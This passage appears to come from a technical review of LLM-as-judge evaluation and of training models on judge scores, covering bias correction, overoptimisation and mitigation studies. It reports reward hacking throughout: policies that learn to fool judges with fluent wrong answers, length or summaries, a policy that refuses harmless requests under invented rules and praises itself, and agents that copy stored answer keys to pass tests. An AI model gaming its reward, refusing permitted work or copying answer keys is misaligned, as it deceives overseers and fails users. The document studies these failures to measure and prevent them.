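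A correction estimated from labels for one selection rule can also be wrong for another. In the trait example, the judge bias on selected answers is 0.93 points with 4 candidates and 1.66 with 16, so using the 4-candidate correction on a system that chooses from 16 would overstate quality by 0.73 points. The evaluator therefore needs new labels after increasing the number of candidates. Training the model on judge scores can also change the residuals.

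An evaluator who compares several rules and keeps the best faces the winner's curse again. One remedy is to label new prompts for the winning rule. Another is to estimate the value of the whole procedure, including the choice of rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, for systems that try many prompts or programs. They freeze a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly split a separate set of test items in two. They use one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to measure how well the weighted mix performs. The average over the splits estimates how well this way of choosing works on new items, but not the score of one particular winner.

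In each case, the evaluator should usually choose the prompts for labelling at random. With reference labels for 10% of the 5,000 prompts, Landesberg estimated recovery at 23.2% (95% interval 17.3% to 29.1%), compared with 21.0% using all the labels. Concentrating the labels on prompts where the judge's top two scores were close made the estimate less precise than random sampling did. Its variance was 20% higher when a quarter of the prompts had labels, and twice as high when half did.

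## Experiments that train models on judge scores

Training on judge scores changes the model, and so changes which answers the judge scores, whereas best-of-N selection can only pick from answers the model already writes. In the usual method, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning its distribution over answers to each prompt.

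In the earlier example, a closing summary adds two points to the judge score without improving quality. One answer in ten had such a summary, so the average judge bias was 0.2 points. Selecting from 64 candidates raised that share to 75%. Training could push it close to 100%, which would bring the bias close to two points. An evaluator who still subtracted 0.2 would then overrate the model by about 1.8 points.

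### Splitting the gradient

For a policy with parameters w, let F(w) be the average judge score, Q(w) the average human label and B(w) the judge bias. Then:

F(w) = Q(w) + B(w)

A gradient, written ∇, gives the rate at which a quantity changes with each parameter. Taking the gradient of both sides gives:

∇F = ∇Q + ∇B

Each training step moves the parameters a short distance along ∇F. The ∇Q part makes the answers better, and the ∇B part makes the judge overrate them more. The algorithm has only the judge scores, so it can't separate the two parts.

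For a small step of size η, true quality changes by about:

η × (|∇Q|² + ∇Q · ∇B)

The first term is never negative, but the second is negative if the changes that increase the judge's bias also make the answers worse. For the closing summary, the second term is zero if adding a summary doesn't change the rest of the answer. Quality then keeps improving, but the judge score increasingly overstates it. If the summary displaces useful content, quality can fall.

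True quality is most likely to decline late in training. At the policy with the highest true quality, ∇Q is zero, so the next step follows only ∇B and moves away from that policy.

An inaccurate judge doesn't always cause a decline, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount. In this case ∇B is zero, so training on the judge scores is as good as training on the true grades.

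### Why subtracting the average error gives no protection

Suppose a developer measures the judge's bias before training and subtracts it from every reward, as PPI subtracts it from an average. The measured bias c is a constant, so subtracting it doesn't change the gradient of the training objective F: ∇(F − c) = ∇F. The model learns the same thing it would have learned without the correction.

The popular training algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If three answers score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, subtracting their average of 0.6 gives +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. Taking 0.2 off every score beforehand lowers the average to 0.4 and leaves these differences unchanged. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, multiplying the scores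 by a tuning weight λ has no effect either, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor.

Even a separate correction for each topic or difficulty level cancels out, because all the answers in a group respond to the same prompt and so get the same correction. Only a correction that differs between those answers can change what the model learns.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimization curves

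Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise for it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as an extreme form of this, in which a higher proxy score (here the judge score) means lower true quality. In the notation above, this means B(w) grows faster than F(w).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimised against reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Measuring true quality at many points would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people.

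The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over answers the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is than the old one to write each answer. As the KL divergence increased, the gold score at first rose roughly with its square root, then fell. Both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection could produce this pattern.

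### Why labels from an earlier policy expire

PPI requires the labelled and judged answers to come from the same model, so labels on the original policy's answers no longer qualify after training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives figures for how wrong the old labels can be.

Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and judge its own answers without a reference solution. Training then taught the model to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The answer format suppressed the model's written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. An answer key that played no part in training supplied the true grades for 1,319 test questions:

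| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge passes | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Judge bias | 50.7 points | 73.5 points |
| Wrong answers the judge passes | 65.1% | 90.6% |

The last row comes from one of three training runs, and the "after" figures in the other rows are averages over all three.

With labels from before training, PPI would subtract 50.7 points from the pass rate of 93.8% and estimate an accuracy of 43%, more than twice the true value. Rogan-Gladen would do far worse. Using the judge's original sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 35%, it would estimate 92%, because the formula attributes the higher pass rate to more correct answers. Rogan-Gladen coped better than PPI earlier, when the share of good answers changed. Here that share barely changed, but the judge's specificity fell sharply.

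The judge was also the model in training, so a change in the judge could have caused some of this. But when Zhou tested the original judge on the new wrong answers to 128 of the questions, its false-pass rate still rose from 65% to 89%. Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised accuracy by about three points without inflating the pass rate.

Replacing the judge after training wouldn't have solved the problem. Gemma 3 12B, which played no part in the training, passed 76% of the wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards. A panel that accepted an answer only if judges from three model families all agreed passed 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards.

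Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the answer it was grading did help. This cut false passes from 72% to 1%, and they stayed near zero when Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward. The method works only when the question has a definite answer and the judge can usually find it.

### A judge weaker than the policy

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report similar results from Google DeepMind with larger models. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The trained model could solve slightly fewer at first but soon surpassed the judge.

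Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. Training on the correct answers produced 77.3% accuracy. By the later stages, nearly every answer contained text that imitated the judge or another participant, and the judge's written assessments had shrunk from about 3,000 words to 500. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and couldn't have known when to stop training.

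The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also fell steadily. For pass/fail grades, the researchers' measure of this correlation is the same as ρ, which limits how many human labels a judge can save. Training therefore affects an evaluation that uses the same judge in two ways: the old estimate of the judge's bias goes out of date, and the judge adds less precision to estimates made with new human labels.

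The researchers also trained the model to criticise its own answers before the judge graded them, and rewarded it for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong. This raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and largely prevented the later decline. It worked only with a limit on the length of the criticism, because longer criticisms succeeded almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text.

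### What determines how badly a judge fails

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the policy learned to exploit it faster. Weakening the judge lowers both its ability and its ability relative to the policy, and either change could explain the result. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations by pairing policies and judges of different sizes.

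Wang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, with eight answers per problem and 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. The table shows the smaller policy's results on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps. The last column covers the policy's training answers before training and in steps 101 to 150. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

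| Judge | AUC | Correct answers | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
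| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |

With the OLMo-2 1B judge, the bias grew from 29 to 98 percentage points. PPI with the original labels would have estimated the final policy's accuracy at 71%, when the true accuracy was 2%.

No combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points at any stage. The training method could improve the larger policy, because rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points with the same reward, which might be chance, so its failure to improve can't be attributed entirely to the judge. But the large declines seem to come from the judges, since the smaller policy's accuracy stayed at about 32% when Wang rewarded correct answers.

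To measure how far each judge had failed, Wang calculated:

fooled fraction = (current false-pass rate − initial false-pass rate) / (1 − initial false-pass rate)

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge passes wrong answers as often as it did at the start of training, and 1 if it passes all of them. Across the 12 combinations, the final fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC, so better judges tended to be fooled less. A judge's size did not predict the result well across model families. Among judges with seven or eight billion parameters, the fooled fraction ended at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

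The speed at which the judges were fooled also suggests that a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy. The 3B Qwen judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy, yet its fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. A second pair of judge-policy combinations also supported this interpretation.

Still, 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and most had only two to four training runs. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The study therefore provides little evidence about the case Kenton and colleagues examined, where the policy surpasses the judge.

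The fooled judges mostly accepted fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong operation or an incorrect sum. A reader who didn't check the arithmetic would see nothing suspicious in these answers.

Training also moved the policies much further from their starting points than selection could have. According to a bound that Wahi cites, choosing the best of N answers gives a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 for 64 candidates. In two runs with the 1.5B policy and the 7B judge, the divergence was 13.5 to 15.8 when the fooled fraction reached 0.3. By that bound, selection would need at least two million candidates to move as far.

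Wang's results also qualify a limit that Zhou proposes. A judge can only overrate wrong answers, so its bias can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. In Zhou's experiments, when the model could write out its reasoning, it started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap after training was small, at 9 to 13 points. But the limit depends on the current policy's accuracy, which can fall during training. In Wang's experiment with the OLMo-2 1B judge, the share of wrong answers rose from 67% to 98% during training, and the limit rose with it.

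### Reasoning judges

A judge that reasons at length before giving a score should be harder to fool. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale, tested this on general instructions, which have no answer key. They used the large model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, and then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores.

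When judges gave a score straight away, most policies eventually earned the maximum score from the judge used in training, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and penalizing policies for moving too far from the original policy didn't prevent it.

With reasoning judges, the gold scores rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. But the researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from one such policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and in every one it refused a harmless request, cited an invented rule to justify the refusal, and praised its own response. This trick still worked after they rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target it.

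The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, though it comes from the same developer, OpenAI. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed an eight-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Policies based on two other models didn't do as well there.

This is a serious problem for any study that uses a stronger AI judge in place of people. The training judge and the gold judge made the same mistake, so the gap between their scores stayed small. In the notation above, the researchers could measure only the difference between the two judges' biases, and both biases had increased together. People would presumably have given a failing grade to a refusal to write a harmless essay, so even a few dozen human labels on the final policy's outputs would probably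 have exposed the failure.

The experiment also shows that a judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to its value in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used written criteria but no reasoning scored 89.7 for agreement, where 100 is perfect, and the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the gold judge's scores fell for policies trained on the larger judge and rose for those trained on the reasoning judge.

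The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reasoning judges trained without that reasoning led to the usual decline. One possible explanation is that judges that learned to copy the reasoning also picked up the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit one judge could exploit the other.

### Accuracy and usefulness as a reward

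A more accurate judge can be a less useful source of rewards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* had judges grade medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria, and compared marking each criterion true or false with rating it from 0 to 10. The study trained two small policies with each of two judges and tested them on four sets of questions, which gave 16 comparisons.

Ratings led to the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That alone is weak evidence, since a fair coin flipped 16 times would land heads at least 10 times with 23% probability. The pattern was clearer for the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. With this judge, ratings led to the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, and their average advantage across all eight was about one percentage point. Yet ratings made this judge less accurate in all four settings where the researchers checked its verdicts.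 For the weaker judge, ratings improved accuracy in three of four settings but led to the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

Ties are a likely reason. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing from a group in which all eight answers get the same reward. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting. Accuracy over all answers doesn't reflect these ties, just as the overall correlation in the best-of-four experiment was a poor guide to how well a judge could choose between answers to one prompt.

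GPT-OSS-120B did the final grading, as in the same study's selection experiment, so some of the one-point advantage could come from biases it shares with GPT-OSS-20B.

### Cases from production systems

Optimization against a judge can change a model's prompt instead of its parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems, mainly for contract review, that rewrite their own prompts. One model proposes a change to the prompt, and the system keeps it if the measured score doesn't fall.

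In one case, the system changed a prompt so that every explanation used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision in finding contract defects stayed the same. The exact size of the increase is unreliable because most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases and each figure comes from a single run.

Faulty labels can have the same effect as a faulty judge. In one case, a software bug recorded some contract violations as compliant. The system deleted correct tax rules from its prompt because flagging those violations had counted as a mistake. In an early prototype that tuned a judge to match reference scores, the winning change deleted the judge's grading instructions. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

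Wahi reports a pass rate of 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% in a clean test. Wahi attributes the 100% to agents that found stored answer keys and copied the expected answers, rather than to optimization against a judge. People grading the outputs against the same key would also have passed them, so the residuals would have been zero and PPI would have left the 100% unchanged.

The 47 cases are enough to rule out luck, because a system with a true pass rate of 68.1% would have about a one in 70 million chance of passing them all. One case also had a nonsensical expected answer that no honest analysis would produce, so a perfect score was itself a warning. But 47 cases are too few to estimate the system's true pass rate precisely, since passing 32 of them gives a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%.

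Small suites are much worse at confirming real improvements. In Wahi's largest suite, which has 100 cases, one round of changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the system could learn from and by 10.5 points on the 19 it couldn't. The 10.5-point gain is only two more passes, but Wahi considers the result good evidence that the improvement carries over to new cases.

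## Using human labels while a model is being trained

During training, a developer can use human labels either to monitor the model or to change what it learns. Monitoring means labelling answers from saved versions of the model (checkpoints) and stopping training when the answers get worse. This does not change the reward, so training keeps pushing the model towards answers that the judge overrates. To change what the model learns, the developer must use the labels to alter the reward, the judge or the training objective.

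### Monitoring checkpoints

True quality often declines late in training, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also notes, so a developer who can tell when the decline began can go back to an earlier checkpoint.

To do so, the developer draws a fresh random sample of answers at each checkpoint, has people label them, and computes a PPI estimate of quality. The same labels also show the judge's current bias, which is worth tracking separately because it can grow while quality holds steady. In Zhou's experiment, accuracy barely moved while the bias grew by 23 points, so a rule to stop training only when quality fell might never have been triggered.

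The number of labels needed at each of two checkpoints, for 80% power at the 5% level, is:

n = 2 × residual variance × (2.8 / change)²

With a residual variance of 0.17, detecting a five-point change in judge bias takes about 1,070 labels at each checkpoint. Detecting a five-point fall in quality with the original PPI takes about the same number, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the residuals. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints can reduce the number, as it does in comparisons between models. Large failures take far fewer labels to detect. With the same residual variance, detecting a 23-point rise like the one in Zhou's experiment would take about 50 labels per checkpoint.

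A developer could instead track the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, as Kenton and colleagues did with an answer checker. With human labels, this test does not reduce the amount of labelling needed. If people and the judge each pass half of the answers, detecting a fall in correlation from 0.6 to 0.5 takes about 1,090 labels at each checkpoint.

Repeated checks require more labels. If a developer compares ten later checkpoints with the first one and nothing has changed, there is a 29% chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5%, but it requires about 1,810 labels per checkpoint, or roughly 20,000 in total.

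Choosing the checkpoint with the highest estimate leads to the winner's curse again. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the highest estimate will be about 1.9 points too high on average with 1,070 labels per checkpoint, and 4.5 points too high with 200. As before, new labels for the chosen checkpoint remove this bias.

Even perfect monitoring can't improve on the best checkpoint from training on the judge's rewards. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, that checkpoint was less accurate than a model trained on the correct answers.

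### Corrections that depend on the answer

Subtracting from the rewards changes training only when the amount differs between answers. In the earlier example, a closing summary added two points to the judge's score, so the developer could subtract two points from answers that end with a summary.

The developer has to estimate those two points from labels. Only about 20 of 200 randomly chosen answers would have a summary, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.18 points. Subtracting 1.8 points would leave a small reward for summaries, which training could still exploit, though more slowly. Subtracting 2.2 would teach the model to avoid summaries. Even an exact correction is enough only if the remaining errors are unrelated to anything else the model can change.

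Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a correction for length in *Unlocking the Critic*. Instead of an ordinary judge, they used a critic, a network that predicts whether an answer will turn out to be correct. The critic had learned from 563,200 program-graded answers to mathematics problems. They then froze it and used its scores to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The critic gave longer answers lower scores, even among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect (correlation −0.43). Longer answers were also more often incorrect, so removing the whole relation between score and length would have discarded useful information. The researchers therefore measured the effect of length separately among correct and incorrect answers, averaged the two effects, and subtracted this average effect from the score.

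They trained one policy without the correction, two with part of it and one with all of it. "Strength" in the table is the spread of the correction among answers to the same problem, divided by the score gap between right and wrong answers. Accuracy is measured on the 30 problems of the AIME 2026 mathematics competition.

| Correction | Strength | Change in answer length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
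|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Levels off at 2,828 tokens | 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Levels off at 3,558 tokens | 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Full | 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Accuracy started at 21.2%, so three of the four policies ended up less accurate than they began. Without the correction, answers got shorter. With the full correction, they got longer until 97% of the training answers hit the length limit and the average answer restated its result 68 times. The correction was right only on average. In a similar version that the researchers later adopted, longer answers still tended to score lower among right answers (correlation −0.26) and higher among wrong ones (+0.22).

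Each row is a single run of between 87 and 257 steps, so the exact figures are uncertain. The peak of 29.2% is also partly luck. Li and colleagues estimate it at 25.7% after allowing for how many times they tested the policy.

The run with the full correction also shows that monitoring a model only on its training problems can miss a large drop in accuracy elsewhere. On the training problems, the critic's average score stayed within 7.5 points of the true accuracy throughout, and accuracy fell only from 53% at its peak to 50% near the end. On AIME, where the policy could write longer answers, accuracy fell by almost half. Developers should therefore monitor the model on prompts and settings that resemble its intended use.

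Turning the corrected score into a pass or a fail worked better, because raising a score that already passes earns the policy no extra reward. In three runs of more than 300 steps, average answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value and accuracy didn't collapse. In the one run that the researchers evaluated on four test sets, average accuracy rose only from 40.0% to 41.1%. Training on the program's own grades reached only 41.8%, so this was a weak test of how much training with the critic could improve accuracy.

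The pass threshold also became outdated during training. At the start, the share of answers that passed was up to one percentage point higher than the share that were correct. By step 300 the difference was about five points, compared with 1.3 points in a run where the program graded a random half of the answers.

### Calibrated probabilities as rewards

A judge that gives probabilities is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used such a judge to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics without reference answers. The judge was about 15 times as large as the policy. The researchers asked it about each answer with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, averaged the probabilities, and adjusted the result:

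log-odds of the reward = a × log-odds of the judge's probability + b

They estimated a and b from 1,024 labelled answers by four other models and kept them fixed during training.

After 100 steps, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when training used the answer key and 72.8% when it used random rewards. The average reward stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to fool the judge. But 100 steps is a short run, and the judge was much stronger than the policy, which should make it hard to fool. Each type of reward had only one training run, and the researchers' company built the judge.

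The experiment doesn't show that calibration caused the improvement, because no run used the unadjusted scores. The fitted value of *a* was 1.04, so the adjustment mostly shifted the log-odds by a constant. A less well calibrated judge built on the same base model reached 75.5%, and the difference of 1.3 points could be due to chance.

Calibration also depends on the questions. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, while 17% were correct. Accuracy on MATH-500 then rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training with the answer key.

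Even a perfectly calibrated judge can be exploited. Suppose one in five of the answers it scores at 0.8 has a closing summary, and 60% of these are correct, compared with 85% of the others. The score is calibrated, because 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 85% = 80%. If the policy learns to end every answer with a summary and this pattern holds, only 60% of the answers the judge scores at 0.8 will be correct.

### Retraining the judge

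Another approach is to label answers from the current policy, retrain the judge on them, and continue training the policy with the new judge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this with small reward models as judges. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger "gold" reward model replaced the human labeler and chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the policy on the new model's scores.

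In the first round, the gold score eventually fell below zero as the policy moved away from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive over the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit a reward model, even after the researchers replaced that model. A developer who notices the exploitation late may therefore have to discard the trained policy as well as the judge.

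Retraining makes the judge more accurate on the current policy's answers, but its errors may still not average zero, and measuring that bias requires a separate set of labels. The labels used for retraining also start to go out of date as soon as the policy's training resumes. In every round, the gap between the distributions of the two models' scores widened again once the policy had moved far enough.

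### Putting the correction into the training objective

PPI can correct the gradient itself instead of the judge. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, write this version as:

corrected gradient = gradient from human labels + λ × (judge's gradient on unlabelled data − judge's gradient on labelled data)

As with averages, the bracket is zero on average if the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution, so the result is unbiased for any fixed λ. However many judge scores are used, the variance again can't fall below σ²(1 − ρ²)/n, where n is the number of human labels in a training step, σ² is the variance of the gradient from one human label, and ρ is the correlation between the human and judge gradients.

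In reinforcement learning, the policy changes at every step, so the unbiased version needs new labels at every step. With 16 labelled prompts per step and eight answers to each, 300 steps would require 38,400 labels. Frankel and colleagues therefore also allow the trusted grades to come from a reward model trained on human labels, but any bias in that model remains.

They propose accepting some bias in return for less noise. Let V be the variance limit above and ∇B the gradient of the judge bias, as before. With a very large number of judge scores, the weight on the human labels that minimises the squared error in one step is:

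a = |∇B|² / (|∇B|² + V)

If |∇B|² and V are both 1, then a is 0.5 and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. But noise partly cancels over many steps, while a bias in a constant direction adds up. After 100 such steps, the unbiased version would have a typical total error of 10, and the version with a = 0.5 would have an error of about 50. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that a bias persists and describe a variant that removes it over time. They report better results than with unbiased methods, but a policy trained for longer might exploit the remaining bias.

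Training on a fixed set of answers doesn't require new labels at every step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can train on fixed pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, first calculate the DPO loss with AI labels on many pairs. They then subtract the average difference between the losses with AI and human labels on a smaller set. If different models wrote the two sets, they weight the human-labelled pairs to match the larger set. The corrected loss is unbiased if the weights are right, but only for the fixed pairs. It may be of little use for judging new kinds of answers that the trained policy writes.

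Their experiments flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge and restored the original labels for a fifth of the pairs. On a task of writing positive film reviews, the corrected method beat the original model in 93.3% of comparisons. Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels won 83.9%, and DPO with every label correct won 96.1%.

Random flips, however, don't favour any kind of answer, so the experiment didn't test the systematic errors that the method is meant to correct. The comparison also left out a model trained only on the restored fifth. That model might have done just as well, because labels with 40% random errors add almost nothing to human labels, as in the earlier simulations of a judge with 60% sensitivity and specificity.

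### Reusing old labels

Weights can in principle also make old labels valid for a new policy. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to those of the policy that wrote the labelled answers. In simplified form:

estimated win rate = average predicted preference for the new policy's answers + average of [weight × (human label − predicted preference)] on the old answers

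An answer's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the new policy is five times as likely as the old one to write an answer, that answer counts five times. The developer then trains the new policy to maximise this estimate, with a penalty for moving too far from the old policy.

The method is doubly robust, which means its estimate approaches the true win rate as the data grow if either the weights or the predicted preferences are correct. A developer who knows exactly which model wrote the labelled answers can therefore use a biased judge for the predictions, provided the old policy could have written every answer the new one writes.

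This increases variance, which grows very quickly as the policy changes. By a standard approximation, 1,000 old labels are as informative as at most 1,000/e^KL new ones, where KL is the divergence between the old and new policies. At a divergence of 3.2, about what selecting the best of 64 answers can produce, they are as informative as at most 41 new labels. At 13.5, as in one of Wang's training runs, they are less informative than a single new label.

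Xu and colleagues cap very large weights to limit this variance, as do Xia and colleagues in a related method. But the largest weights belong to answers that the new policy produces much more often than the old one did, and these may be the answers that exploit the judge. If the cap reduces a weight from 1,000 to 10, only 1% of the correction for that answer remains. Xia and colleagues' guarantee assumes that no weight reaches the cap, so it is most relevant to policies that have changed little.

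### Which tests used human labels

| Study | Labels treated as true | Judge errors | Who or what graded the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Larger reward model | Errors of small reward models | The same larger reward model |
| Li and colleagues | Answer-checking program | Errors of a trained critic | The same program |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Answer keys | Errors of an AI judge | Answer keys |
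| Xia and colleagues, film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | Random flips | Sentiment classifier |
| Xia and colleagues, summaries and dialogue | People | Random flips | GPT-4o-mini |

Only the last test used human labels, and its judge errors were artificial. The mathematics labels came from answer keys, which are independent of the judge, so those results are good evidence for tasks with a definite answer. Results that use a stronger model in place of people are less convincing, because the policy may learn to fool both models, as in the earlier experiment with reasoning judges.

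Developers retrain reward models on human labels, a practice Wolf and colleagues trace to a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues on training a helpful and harmless assistant. But the fact that developers do this doesn't show how much retraining helps compared with using the same labels another way.

The datasets for summaries and dialogue already include a human label for every pair, so researchers could replace the random flips with a real judge's verdicts and also train a model on the human-labelled fifth alone. They would need new human labels only to grade the final policies.
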